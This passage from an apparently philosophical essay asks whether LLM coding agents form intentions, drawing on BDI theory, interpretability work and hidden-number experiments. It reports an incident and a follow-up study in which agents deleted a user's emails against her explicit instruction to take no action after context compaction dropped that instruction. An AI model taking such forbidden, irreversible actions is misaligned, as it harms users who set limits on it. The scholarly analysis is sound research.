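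Function vectors meet this standard to some extent, because they trigger the same task across many inputs. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) suggested that these vectors may play part of the role of intentions. However, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that showing a model examples of a task does not produce the same function vector as describing the task in words. The two kinds of prompt trigger mechanisms that only partly overlap. Perhaps a single intention can take two internal forms. If so, a researcher who tracked only one might wrongly conclude that the intention had disappeared.

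Both candidates look least like intentions when it comes to commitment. The feature for "rabbit" was active at the same time as features for other possible endings, such as "habit", and all of them seemed to influence the words leading up to the rhyme. Sampling then decided the last word. As Williams puts it, a model might end the poem with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with something else in the others. He concludes that these features bias the outcome without settling it. He allows that researchers may yet find another state that settles it, but suspects that the problem is more fundamental, because these models always have many features active at once.

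The overall result is mixed, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page. It also concerns very short plans that the model has not written down. The end of a line of verse is perhaps ten tokens away, whereas the coding agent may write a plan and reach its second step thousands of tokens later.

### Matching internal states to roles

Goldstein and Levinstein's approach follows the same pattern as Williams's. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) sets out this pattern as a general method. A researcher picks a candidate internal state, *R*, and lists the features of beliefs (*F*<sub>B</sub>), desires (*F*<sub>D</sub>) and intentions (*F*<sub>I</sub>). If *R* has the features on exactly one of the lists, the researcher concludes that *R* is that kind of state.

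Williams found a state with some features of intention but not others, and this rule doesn't settle whether such a state is an intention. He is comfortable with that because he doubts the question has a clear yes-or-no answer.

Friedman and Duede worry instead that a state can meet a list of criteria and still be something else. Their example is Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purpose of preparing the defence, whether or not she believes it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to fit with the other things she accepts, so a researcher looking only at internal activity could mistake it for belief. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the situation and see whether the state varies with what is at stake, as acceptance should, or with the evidence, as belief should.

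They raise a similar objection to Williams's conclusion about commitment. People who commit to a plan often keep a Plan B in mind, and may carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. If so, an active feature for "habit" does not show that the model was uncommitted to "rabbit".

This is a fair point about features that are active together, but it does not account for random sampling. A fallback is for when the original plan fails. If the poem ends in "habit" only because sampling happened to select it, and nothing was wrong with "rabbit", then "habit" was not working as a fallback. To tell whether it was, a researcher would have to compare runs where the first choice meets an obstacle with runs where it does not.

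Friedman and Duede think the search for internal states needs behavioural evidence, which comparisons like this provide. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and what stays in its context window. They also think researchers could use this evidence to learn how far to trust a model, or how to steer it, without deciding whether it has mental states. That may be true, but behaviour alone may not reveal commitment, because an agent that keeps a decision can act just like one that reaches the same decision again at every step.

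In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of evidence by comparing an agent's moves through a grid world with the best possible moves and examining the model's internal representations. However, they study goals rather than intentions, and an agent could pursue a goal perfectly while replanning its route after every move.

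### Intentions as predictions

An interpretationist does not need to look inside the model. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish 2024) adopts a view of this sort from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system really has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them lets us predict its behaviour, and no other practical method does as well. Frankish chose this approach because it is generous to language models.

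Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the wedding of the novelist Honoré de Balzac. Its answers were that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was not in Rome that day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he had married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that one could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By the same reasoning, the model has millions of other beliefs.

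Frankish attributes plenty of beliefs to language models but almost no aims, and calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". He sees no reason to think that a language model wants to inform or warn anyone, because it has no needs. He attributes to it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player produces replies that are cooperative by human standards. Any other desires it has are means to that one.

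If this is right, "I'll rewrite the rounding function" is just a move in the chat game. But Frankish was writing about chatbots, which did little except produce text. He argues that people aren't only playing the chat game, because what they say is connected to much else that they do. The same is now true of coding agents, which edit files, run tests and respond to the results. We can predict many of these actions by supposing that the agent wants the invoice total to be correct, but not by supposing that it wants to play the chat game. The agent still has no needs, but Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat, which has no needs either, as having a simple desire.

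Attributing intentions to an agent goes a step beyond attributing desires. Dennett advised against attributing richer states than prediction requires, and Frankish explains action with beliefs and desires alone. An interpreter should therefore say that the agent intends to carry out step two only if the intention helps predict something that its beliefs and desires do not. For example, it might help predict that the agent will stick with the rewrite when a slightly better option turns up.

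Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald offer another argument from behaviour, based on names. Suppose the agent traces the fault to the currency code and decides to call it "the early cent", a name nobody has used before. It would be hard to explain how the new name could refer to this bug if language models only passed on meanings from human writing, as a library does, but easier if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument, some outputs can be meaningful only if language models are genuine speakers.

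Some older theories of meaning also connect reference with intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that for Hilary Putnam, referring to water requires an intention to refer to the same stuff as other speakers do. A model without that intention might still borrow the meaning of "water" from the community whose language it uses, but "the early cent", the agent's name for the bug, has no existing use to borrow. The developer who reads the agent's report may start using the name, though, and that could fix its meaning whatever the model intended. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model can intend to refer to something as it writes, not that it can keep to a decision about what to do later.

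### Whose intention is it?

If there is evidence that a model represents an intention, we still need to ask whose intention it is. Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that people with beliefs and aims wrote most of the text that models learn from. It is easier to predict the next word of a document if one can work out what its author believes and wants. Andreas claims that models sometimes do this by forming partial representations of the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text that follows much as the author's own state would.

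Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopaedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 short articles that weren't labelled by author type. By the fifth token of an article, he could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the statements it produced were ones that type believes.

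Andreas describes a network whose articles contradict one another, and says that the network as a whole is therefore clearly not an agent trying to communicate something. It has no view of its own but can write like someone who has one. Similarly, a language model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and each token it samples narrows down the kind of author it is imitating.

By this account, once the coding agent has written its plan, the model represents an author who intends to rewrite the rounding function. This does not yet mean that the model has the intention itself. A detective can represent a burglar's intention to break into a house without intending to break in herself. She treats his plan as a fact about someone else, and may use it to stop him.

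The model is more like an actor, because its representation of the author shapes what it does next. Unlike an actor's character, though, the imagined author has real effects, because the harness carries out its actions. If the imagined author would edit the file, the model outputs that edit and the harness changes the file. Andreas says that where models simulate goal-directed behaviour, they have goals in the sense that a robot's planning software does.

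It therefore matters whether the representation shapes the model's behaviour, since researchers may detect an intention inside a model that has no effect on its output. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that language models can represent what the sender of a message was trying to achieve and still answer only the literal message. The experimenters could read the sender's intent from the model's internal activity and get the model to act on it by adjusting that activity.

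Even when the representation shapes behaviour, it may not amount to commitment. People often change their minds, and a model that imitates authors well will imitate this too. If the transcript reads like the work of an indecisive person, the most likely continuation may drop step two for no good reason. On Andreas's account, how firmly the agent keeps to its plan would depend on how resolute the text makes its author seem.

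### What if intention is only desire and belief?

Some philosophers think that intention consists only of desire and belief. In a simple version of this view, close to one that Robert Audi defended in 1973, you intend to do something if you want to do it more than anything that conflicts with it, and believe that you will. The coding agent would then intend to rewrite the function if it wanted to on balance and believed that it would.

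If this view is right, we only need evidence about the model's beliefs and desires, because intention is not a separate state. Whether the model has commitments then depends on how long the relevant beliefs and desires last and what changes them. An agent that reconsidered everything at each step could still have a lasting intention if it kept reaching the same result.

Bratman rejected this view because he thought a decision adds something to the desires and beliefs behind it. For example, suppose the agent could fix the total equally well by changing the rounding function or by rounding later in the calculation, and it chooses to change the function. If its desires and beliefs are still evenly balanced at the next step, they give it no reason to stay with that choice. An agent with an intention in Bratman's sense would stay with the choice anyway, because it has already decided.

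A defender of the simpler view can reply that making the choice gives the agent more reason to stick with it, because the agent now believes that it will change the function and may already have done some of the work. An experimenter could rule out the effect of completed work by interrupting the agent before it starts, but the belief would remain. One can also explain intention in terms of other attitudes without giving up commitment, as Cohen and Levesque did when they built persistence into their definition of a persistent goal.

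### Four roles to test

Researchers can test what an intention does without first settling what it is. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still describes intention by the roles it has in the accounts of Bratman and of Cohen and Levesque.

The checklist below condenses their accounts into four roles, with examples from the invoice case. The last column gives a less interesting explanation that an experimenter would have to rule out, usually by running the same agent without the plan or with a different one.

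| Role | What a committed agent would do | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Return to step two after an unrelated interruption, and keep to it when a slightly better option appears | It would have chosen the rewrite at that point even without a plan |
| Filtering | Refuse to promise another team that the file will stay unchanged this week, or point out the conflict | It refuses all such requests |
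| Means–end reasoning | Find the function and the code that depends on it, and try another way if the first edit fails | It is following a routine that it would follow for any bug |
| Conditional release | Drop step two if the rounding function proves sound or the developer cancels the request, but not because an unrelated test fails | It drops its plan after any setback |

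## Can a plan that exists only as text in the context window be an intention?

Some would say that these tests are pointless for an agent like the one in the invoice example, because a plan that exists only as text could never be an intention. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent is committed to a plan only if it stores a state that persists after the decision and limits its later choices.
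2. A language model computes its output afresh at every step.
3. The written plan is only one more input to that computation, like the test output or the developer's messages.
4. Therefore, an agent whose plan exists only as text in the context window has no commitment to it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued along similar lines about chatbots that people treat as companions. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote him as saying that every step of a conversation is "a separate processing event" and that only a textual record connects the steps. Birch concludes that no companion lasts through the conversation. He was not writing about plans, but his argument, if correct, would also mean that no one lasts from one step to the next to keep a plan.

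The conclusion does not follow without some reason why an input cannot also be a stored state. The text of the plan persists and may well limit what the agent does later, so it could be the stored state that premise 1 requires.

### Does commitment need a store?

Many BDI designs store intentions separately, and some recent work does the same. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a structure with a target and a persistence condition, which specifies how long the intention stays in force. The agent carries this structure from step to step, even while the intention is dormant.

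Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal specifies only what an agent must believe before it drops the goal, and doesn't require the agent to store it. An agent that worked out the same goal from scratch every second would satisfy the definition, provided it never dropped the goal before it had those beliefs.

Bratman's account requires a record of the agent's choice, because an agent that starts from scratch can't tell which of two equally good fixes it chose earlier. That record could be a paragraph of text just as well as a variable in a program.

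A more plausible version of premise 1 requires that the agent's later choices depend on a record of its earlier decision and that the agent treat that record as a decision. A written plan can easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet.

### Recomputing and reconsidering

Like a language-model agent, a BDI interpreter rereads its plan on every cycle. In the control loop from Wooldridge's textbooks, the program reads its intention from the variable I to check whether it has achieved it, and again to decide whether to reconsider it. If rereading a plan ruled out commitment, BDI agents would have no commitments either.

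After reading its plan, an agent running the BDI loop does not choose among its options again unless the function `reconsider` returns yes. A language model instead puts the plan, any doubts about it and everything else in the context through the same network, so any step might amount to a full reconsideration. But the model could also produce the next action from the plan without weighing the alternatives.

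The key–value cache is another reason to doubt that the model starts afresh each time. When the model responds to the failing test, it can reuse the keys and values it computed earlier for the plan, which the test result does not change. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that a new request can reuse stored results if it begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. The harness can therefore append the test result to the transcript without losing the stored results for the plan. Editing the plan makes the stored results unusable from the edit onwards.

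Some evidence suggests that models draw on such earlier results when judging whether an output was their own. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but the experimenters filled in a random word as its answer. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically said it was an accident.

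The experimenters then inserted an internal representation of the word while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. The model called the answer an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Inserting the representation after the answer had no similar effect. Since the conversation up to that question was the same in both cases, the model must have been using something besides the text.

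This shows that "computed afresh" is only partly true. But the cache isn't a second place for the agent to keep its plan, because the model would rebuild the same cache from the same text if no experimenter interfered. Caches also expire, by default after 30 minutes on OpenAI's recent models. If the commitment were in the cache, the agent would lose it when the cache expired, yet still behave exactly as before.

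### Otto's notebook

People also rely on written plans. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some written records are part of the mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. *Agents and Philosophy* summarises their parity principle as the claim that an external process is cognitive if it plays the same functional role as an internal cognitive process would. By this principle, Otto's notebook counts as his memory because it does for him what memory does for other people.

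*Memory in the Loop* (2026) lists Clark and Chalmers's criteria for counting the entries in Otto's notebook as his beliefs: the notebook is a constant in his life, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically endorses what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggest a fourth criterion, that he consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past.

A plan in the context window does well on the first two, at least within a session. The model does not have to look the plan up, although it may use it less as the window fills.

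It is more doubtful that the agent endorses its plan automatically. Otto automatically trusts his notebook, but not a leaflet someone hands him in the street. The coding agent's context contains its own plan alongside error messages, other people's comments and the contents of files it opened. The comparison works only if the agent treats the plan differently from the rest.

Another difficulty is that Otto's notebook supplies him with facts, whereas a plan is supposed to supply an intention. Someone with a shopping list usually intends to shop before she looks at it, and the list fills in the details. Arguably, the paper records what she intends, but the intention itself is in her head. Someone who thinks a text-only plan can be an intention could reply that training has given the model a general tendency to carry out its plans, that the text supplies the particular plan, and that the two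 together make up the intention.

Engineering can also help a plan meet the criteria. According to *Memory in the Loop*, an external store becomes part of an agent's working memory when reading it takes few resources and the loop is built to consult it. The harness meets both conditions for a plan in the transcript, since it sends the plan to the model with every request.

### Adopted or only mentioned?

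Suppose the sentence "rewrite the function that rounds prices" appears four times in the transcript: in the agent's plan, in a list of options it rejected, in an old bug report it opened, and in a colleague's comment. Only the one in the plan states what the agent has decided to do.

A BDI program can avoid this confusion by keeping adopted plans separate from the plan library, as IRMA does. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) describes programs in which the agent creates an intention when it is about to execute a plan from the library.

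In a simple language-model loop, all four occurrences are in one sequence of tokens. But the wording around them differs, such as "I'll" or "I considered", and the harness labels each message with the role of its source, such as "user" or "assistant" (the model).

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether these role labels matter. They gave 25 open-weight models the same passages labelled as a user message, a system message or one of the model's own messages. In 13 models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own messages from the other two types. Seven of the 13 could also recognise their own messages when asked who had written them. One, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

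Whether a message was labeled as the model's or the user's could also change what the model did. Li and colleagues had models play a number-guessing game in which the writer of a message announced that they would choose the secret number. The model was supposed to wait for a guess if the message was labeled as its own, and to guess if it was labeled as the user's. Some models followed this rule, and editing a few internal directions that encoded whose message it was could change which role they took.

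This is probably the best evidence that a model can treat a statement as its own, but it doesn't show that the model has adopted a plan. The mark depends on the label, not on who wrote the text, so a plan that someone planted in the agent's message would also get it, and an option that the agent rejected in its own reasoning presumably would too. The mark can also be fragile. When Li and colleagues removed an empty reasoning block from the formatting of Qwen3.8-27B's earlier messages, the probability that the model claimed them as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10 in non-reasoning mode.

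Perhaps a sentence counts as a plan because of how the program around the model uses it. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) defends this view using the language agents that inhabit Smallville, a simulated town. These agents store their observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in a single file. At the end of each day, an agent uses a model to write a plan for the next day.

Even in Smallville, though, a stored plan may not reach the model when an agent acts. A retrieval function first ranks the stored entries by importance, recency and relevance, and the agent considers only those that rank highly enough. If a plan is never retrieved, it is hard to see how it could function as an intention.

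Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, takes a stricter view. Models can draft plans, but he thinks the surrounding architecture has to adopt, monitor and revise them according to explicit rules. One such rule would specify when a candidate goal becomes an intention, perhaps after a feasibility check or a person's approval. A recorded plan would not be enough without something to act on it. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, make a similar distinction in grading how fully modern systems implement older mechanisms. They put a stored intention record one grade below a mechanism that automatically carries out the corresponding action when triggered.

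These demands are sensible for a reliable system, but they may be too strict as conditions for having an intention. We say that people adopt plans, even though nobody has found an explicit adoption rule in a person's head. If the model reliably acts on the plan it settled on and ignores the ones it merely read about, it treats that plan as adopted, whether or not the harness contains an adoption rule.

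Even a plan that the model treats as adopted is only one influence on its next token, and other text can outweigh it. The IRMA design had a filter between new options and the agent's deliberation, but in a simple agent loop, a stray comment in a log file can reach the model directly. Any resistance to the comment then has to come from the model, so it may vary with the comment's wording. The comment won't necessarily change what the agent does. People hear many suggestions without abandoning their plans, and filters can also let distractions through.

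### Losing a plan without dropping it

A harness can also remove the plan when it compacts the transcript. Something similar happened to Summer Yue in February 2026. She asked the agent program OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete but to take no action until she told it to, and it started clearing her inbox anyway. Willison quotes her explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The same instruction had worked on a test inbox too small to trigger compaction.

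In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment based on this incident. They told an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest which emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the harness gave it a summary and a message such as "continue", and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

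Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One possible reason for the remaining deletions is that a summary can also misstate the task. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary coding work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in a collection of coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 constraints that a summary had dropped and that later came up again, compared with 26 of the 137 that it had kept. The difference could be due to chance. Another 24 dropped constraints never came up again, so losing them did no visible harm.

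An instruction not to act is different from a plan, but a summary could omit step two in the same way. Nobody would have decided to drop it, and no condition for dropping it would have been met. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that stopped pursuing the goal for this reason would not have had a persistent goal.

That standard would also count against people, who often forget their intentions. If a developer means to rewrite a function on Friday but forgets, we would normally say that she had intended to do it. Similarly, the possibility of deletion shows that an agent's commitment is easy to lose, but doesn't show that the agent never had one.

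### Four interventions: a thought experiment

Researchers have measured how closely agents follow written plans, but adherence alone would not show whether an agent is committed to its plan or only conforming to the transcript. The following thought experiment, which uses invented numbers, describes how one might tell the two apart.

In the version of the invoice case with two equally good fixes, the agent can either rewrite the rounding function or round once at the end of the calculation. It has planned to rewrite the function and has just finished writing the test. An experimenter saves the context at this point and restarts the agent from it many times, sometimes after changing the text.

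For comparison, she does the same with a BDI agent that keeps its plan in a separate store and also prints it in a log, but she edits only the log.

| Intervention | BDI agent | Text-driven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the plan | Rewrites the function, because its store is intact | Chooses again and may pick either fix |
| Replace it with a plan to round at the end | Rewrites the function | Probably rounds at the end |
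| Add a comment that rounding at the end would be slightly neater | Rewrites the function, because the benefit is too small to trigger its override | May switch, depending on how much the comment influences it |
| Resample from the same context | Rewrites the function every time | May choose different fixes in different runs |

The deletion result is weaker evidence against the text-driven agent than it looks, because the comparison is unfair. The experimenter deleted that agent's only copy of its plan but left the BDI agent's plan in its store. If the experimenter had deleted the stored plan, the BDI agent would have lost it too. Hiding Otto's notebook would be an unfair test of his memory for the same reason.

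Deleting the plan is still a useful way to test whether it has any effect. If the agent rewrites the function in nine runs out of ten both with and without the plan, the plan made no difference. But the experimenter would have to check what else she had left in the context. If the agent had named its test "rounding function returns wrong total", the name alone could lead it back to the same fix.

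Replacing the agent's plan is more informative if the experimenter puts the new plan in the agent's own message in some runs and in an old bug report in others. An agent that followed the plan equally often in both cases would not be distinguishing between adopting a plan and reading about one. If it followed the plan only when it appeared in its own message, it would be making some such distinction, even though it had been fooled about who wrote the plan.

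The agent might not notice the substitution. Claude Opus 4.1 typically disowned words that experimenters had inserted into its responses, but those words were random. A sensible plan to round at the end would be much harder to spot, because the agent might well have written it. The agent would have a better chance if the harness had kept the reasoning behind the original plan, because that reasoning would not match the new plan.

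The contrary suggestion tests whether the plan makes the agent harder to sway, and for this the experimenter also needs runs without a plan. Suppose that without a plan the agent rounds at the end in 50% of runs, and that the comment raises this to 90%. With the original plan in place, the figures are 10% and 20%. Percentages near zero have little room to fall and those near 100 little room to rise, so it is better to compare odds, the chance of rounding at the end divided by the chance of not doing so:

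- Without the plan, the odds go from 1 to 9, so the comment multiplies them by 9.
- With the plan, they go from 1/9 to 1/4, so the comment multiplies them by 2.25.

In this example, the plan makes the rewrite more likely to begin with and also weakens the effect of the comment. If the comment had multiplied the odds by 9 in both cases, the plan would have been just one consideration among others.

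Resistance is not enough to show commitment, because an agent might ignore good reasons as well as bad ones. The experimenter should also try a comment with evidence that the rounding function is sound, and vary the tone of both comments. A committed agent should respond to the evidence even when it is stated dully, and mostly ignore the point about neatness even when it is written in capital letters. If tone matters more than content, the agent's response has little to do with commitment.

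Resampling works best when done both before and after the agent writes a plan. Before the plan is written, runs should divide between the two fixes, since neither is better. Runs continued from a written plan should mostly stick with whichever fix it names. This would show that writing the plan settled the choice. The experimenter should leave sampling on, because greedy decoding would make every run the same whether or not the agent was committed.

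An agent that conforms to its transcript could show this pattern too, since a transcript that contains a plan usually continues with someone carrying it out. The clearest evidence of commitment would be an agent that sticks with whichever plan it adopted, ignores the same plan when it is only mentioned, resists weak suggestions, and revises its plan when given good evidence. An agent that only crudely conforms to its transcript would fail at least one of these tests.

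A sophisticated conformist might pass all these tests by predicting what a committed author would do next. If it did so reliably, its behaviour would no longer be a reason to deny that it was committed. The argument from regeneration gives no independent reason to think that a real intention needs the right kind of internal state, though someone could still hold that view.

### What would have the commitment?

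So far, I have used "the agent" loosely for several things. The narrowest is the model itself, meaning its trained parameters. While the model works on the invoices, it may also be helping another company whose plan is to leave its rounding function alone. Neither task changes the parameters, so the model can have a general tendency to carry out plans but not a commitment to this particular one.

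A better candidate is a single run, the series of model calls that share one growing transcript. Birch would object that nothing unifies the run, because one step might be processed in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. He compares this to one doctor taking over a patient from another, with clinical notes linking the two doctors.

Keeling and Street reply that two copies of the same model are far more alike than two doctors. They admit this does not help when a provider sends different steps to different models. Their main answer is that Birch looks for the chatbot's mind in the wrong place. They think the mind is a character that emerges in the conversation between user and model, and that this character is real if we need to attribute mental states to it to predict the conversation efficiently. On this view, it does not matter which machine, or even which model, produces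 each step.

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, to which he attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines but is still one cart.

This seems about right for plans. A patient's treatment plan can survive a change of doctor if the new doctor reads the notes and continues it. But Keeling and Street's account fits a coding agent less well than a companion, because they think the character depends on the user and the model modelling each other. An agent that works alone for an hour has little interaction with a user but may still be following a plan.

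Runs are odd bearers of commitment because they can split. When the experimenter restarts the agent ten times from the same context, she gets ten runs with the same plan. If the developer then cancels the request in one run, the other nine will continue with the plan.

The next candidate is the agent loop, which adds the harness to the run. It is a better choice whenever the harness affects whether the plan survives, as it does during compaction. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a system can have abilities its model lacks. In one example, language models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi but played reasonably well once explicit reasoning and verification steps were added. Similarly, a harness that restored the plan after every compaction could keep an agent following a plan it would otherwise lose.

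The last candidate is the whole system, including its files. If the agent saves its plan to disk, a new session can pick it up the next day, after the original transcript is gone, so the commitment could outlast any single run. But two sessions might open the file at once and both start rewriting the function. Unless the system marks step two as taken when the first session starts it, the file does not specify which session should carry it out.

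## Do models hold choices or plans that they have not written down?

All of these candidates keep the plan in text somewhere. People can also make a choice silently, as when one person thinks of a number and the others try to guess it. If a language model could do this, the coding agent might choose between its two equally good fixes before writing anything about them, and deleting the written plan would not undo the choice.

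Some researchers test for latent state persistence, which means keeping an unstated value fixed across several turns of a conversation. Others look for latent planning within a single response, where a model already represents a word it will produce later and this representation shapes the words leading up to it.

### Think of a number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 17 models to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it. The script then had the model reply that it had thought of one. Next, they asked whether the number was, say, 4, and the model had to answer yes or no. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers and recorded how often the model said yes.

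An agent that really has a number in mind should pass a simple check. Call the number *x*. If the agent is honest, it says yes to the question about *i* exactly when *x* = *i*, so the probability of a yes to *i* is the probability that it picked *i*. Since it picks exactly one number, these probabilities add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(*x* = 1) + … + P(*x* = 10) = 1.

Someone who picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the other 40% will say yes 60% of the time when asked about 7, yes 40% of the time when asked about 3, and no when asked about any other number. The proof assumes that the agent does not lie and that its choice does not depend on which number the questioner will name.

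Most of the models' scores were far from one. All the models date from May 2024 to April 2025, so the scores are not direct evidence about 2026 models.

| Sum of "yes" frequencies | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Under 0.05 | o1-mini, o4-mini, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 0.2 to 0.65 | o3-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 |
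| 0.98 to 1.2 | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o (August 2024), Llama 3.1 405B |

(The paper gives o1-mini's score as −0.005, presumably a slip, since frequencies cannot add up to less than zero.)

A score of zero means that the model denied all ten numbers, each in a separate conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models treat each question as a guess, and a guess at a number between 1 and 10 is usually wrong. A more charitable explanation is that the model isn't thinking of any number, so "no" is correct every time, and the only false statement in the conversation is the scripted claim that it has one in mind. Under either explanation, the model has no hidden number that it will confirm.

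The sums close to one look more promising, but they don't by themselves show that a model has chosen a number. The sum for GPT-4o from August 2024 was 1.085. It answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, with a few more yes answers for other numbers. A person who picks a new number for each game would also spread their answers like this, so the spread alone doesn't count against the model.

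The score changes with the range of numbers, which does count against the idea that GPT-4o had picked one. A host who has picked a number should score one whatever the range. When the experimenters asked for a number between 1 and 3, GPT-4o's score rose to 2.18, meaning it said yes to nearly three questions in four. The score fell to 0.08 with numbers from 1 to 20, and was zero with only 1 and 2. The earlier score of 1.085 seems to be a coincidence of having asked about ten numbers.

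There is also reason to doubt that the spread came from a hidden choice. The text before the question was the same in every conversation, and the same text produces the same key–value cache, apart from tiny numerical differences between runs. Any number stored there would therefore have been the same each time. If it was 7, the model should always have said yes to 7 and never to 6. The variation must have come from sampling the answer.

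Results at a lower temperature support this. At 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and to 6 in 8.5%, for a sum of 0.985. It now looked very much like an agent that had thought of 7, but the experimenters had changed only how the program sampled the reply. A strong tendency to say yes to 7 can therefore look like a choice, and 7 is also the number people tend to pick.

Private reasoning made little difference here, perhaps because it came too late. The script supplied the line in which the model claimed to have a number, so models such as o3-mini apparently had no turn of their own in which to pick one first.

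The same thing may explain DeepSeek-R1's success in another of the experiments. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and mentally perform a card trick on them, with steps such as repeating the sequence, moving the first few numbers to the end and setting one aside. The trick guarantees that the last number left matches the one set aside. Without written reasoning, most models got a match in under 6% of trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, in 26%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, got all 150 right.

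The script supplied the model's replies in this game too, so DeepSeek-R1 could have made up four numbers at the end, worked through the steps in its reasoning and reported a matching pair. Huang and colleagues attribute its success to the reasoning text rather than to any hidden memory. The ability to construct a consistent past is useful, but it can make an agent appear to have made a choice long before it did.

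### Contradictions with and without a secret

The number game has one question per conversation. Huang and colleagues also tested how long a model could keep answering as if it had an object in mind, in a version of Twenty Questions with up to 250 questions. The model was supposed to think of an object and answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial failed as soon as no object in the experimenters' set of 60 fit all the answers so far.

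GPT-4o mini (July 2024) contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o (August 2024) lasted about 75 questions on average and reached the end without a contradiction in 27 of its 200 trials. Huang and colleagues argue that a player with a fixed object in mind only has to compare it with the object in the question, while a player without one has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

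If forgetting the object were the whole problem, reminding the model of it should solve it. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, and also tried giving it the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on:

| What GPT-4o received | Mean questions before a contradiction | Trials with no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| The rankings | 55.3 | 3% |
| The object, named at every step | 68.3 | 21% |
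| Both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

Naming the object at every step helped a few more trials reach the end, but the average trial got slightly shorter. Even when given both the object and the rankings, the model contradicted itself nearly three times out of four. These figures suggest that much of the trouble has other causes, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is keeping track of the hidden object.

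Some of the contradictions may come from the rankings, which cover different objects for each property. The elephant appears in the list for weight, but the list for density consists mostly of materials such as ice, glass and gold. A model that had chosen an elephant would still have to guess how its density compares with theirs, and might guess differently on different occasions. An agent can therefore know what it has chosen and still contradict itself about what follows from that choice, so contradictions in this game are weak evidence about hidden choices.

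### Hangman

A better test would be to ask the model directly whether it stands by one choice. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models host Hangman, in which the host thinks of a secret word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all were meant to fit the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and denied the rest.

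They tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, open-weight models released in 2025, with 50 games per condition. The percentages below are for games of Hangman that the model passed:

| What the model can consult | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
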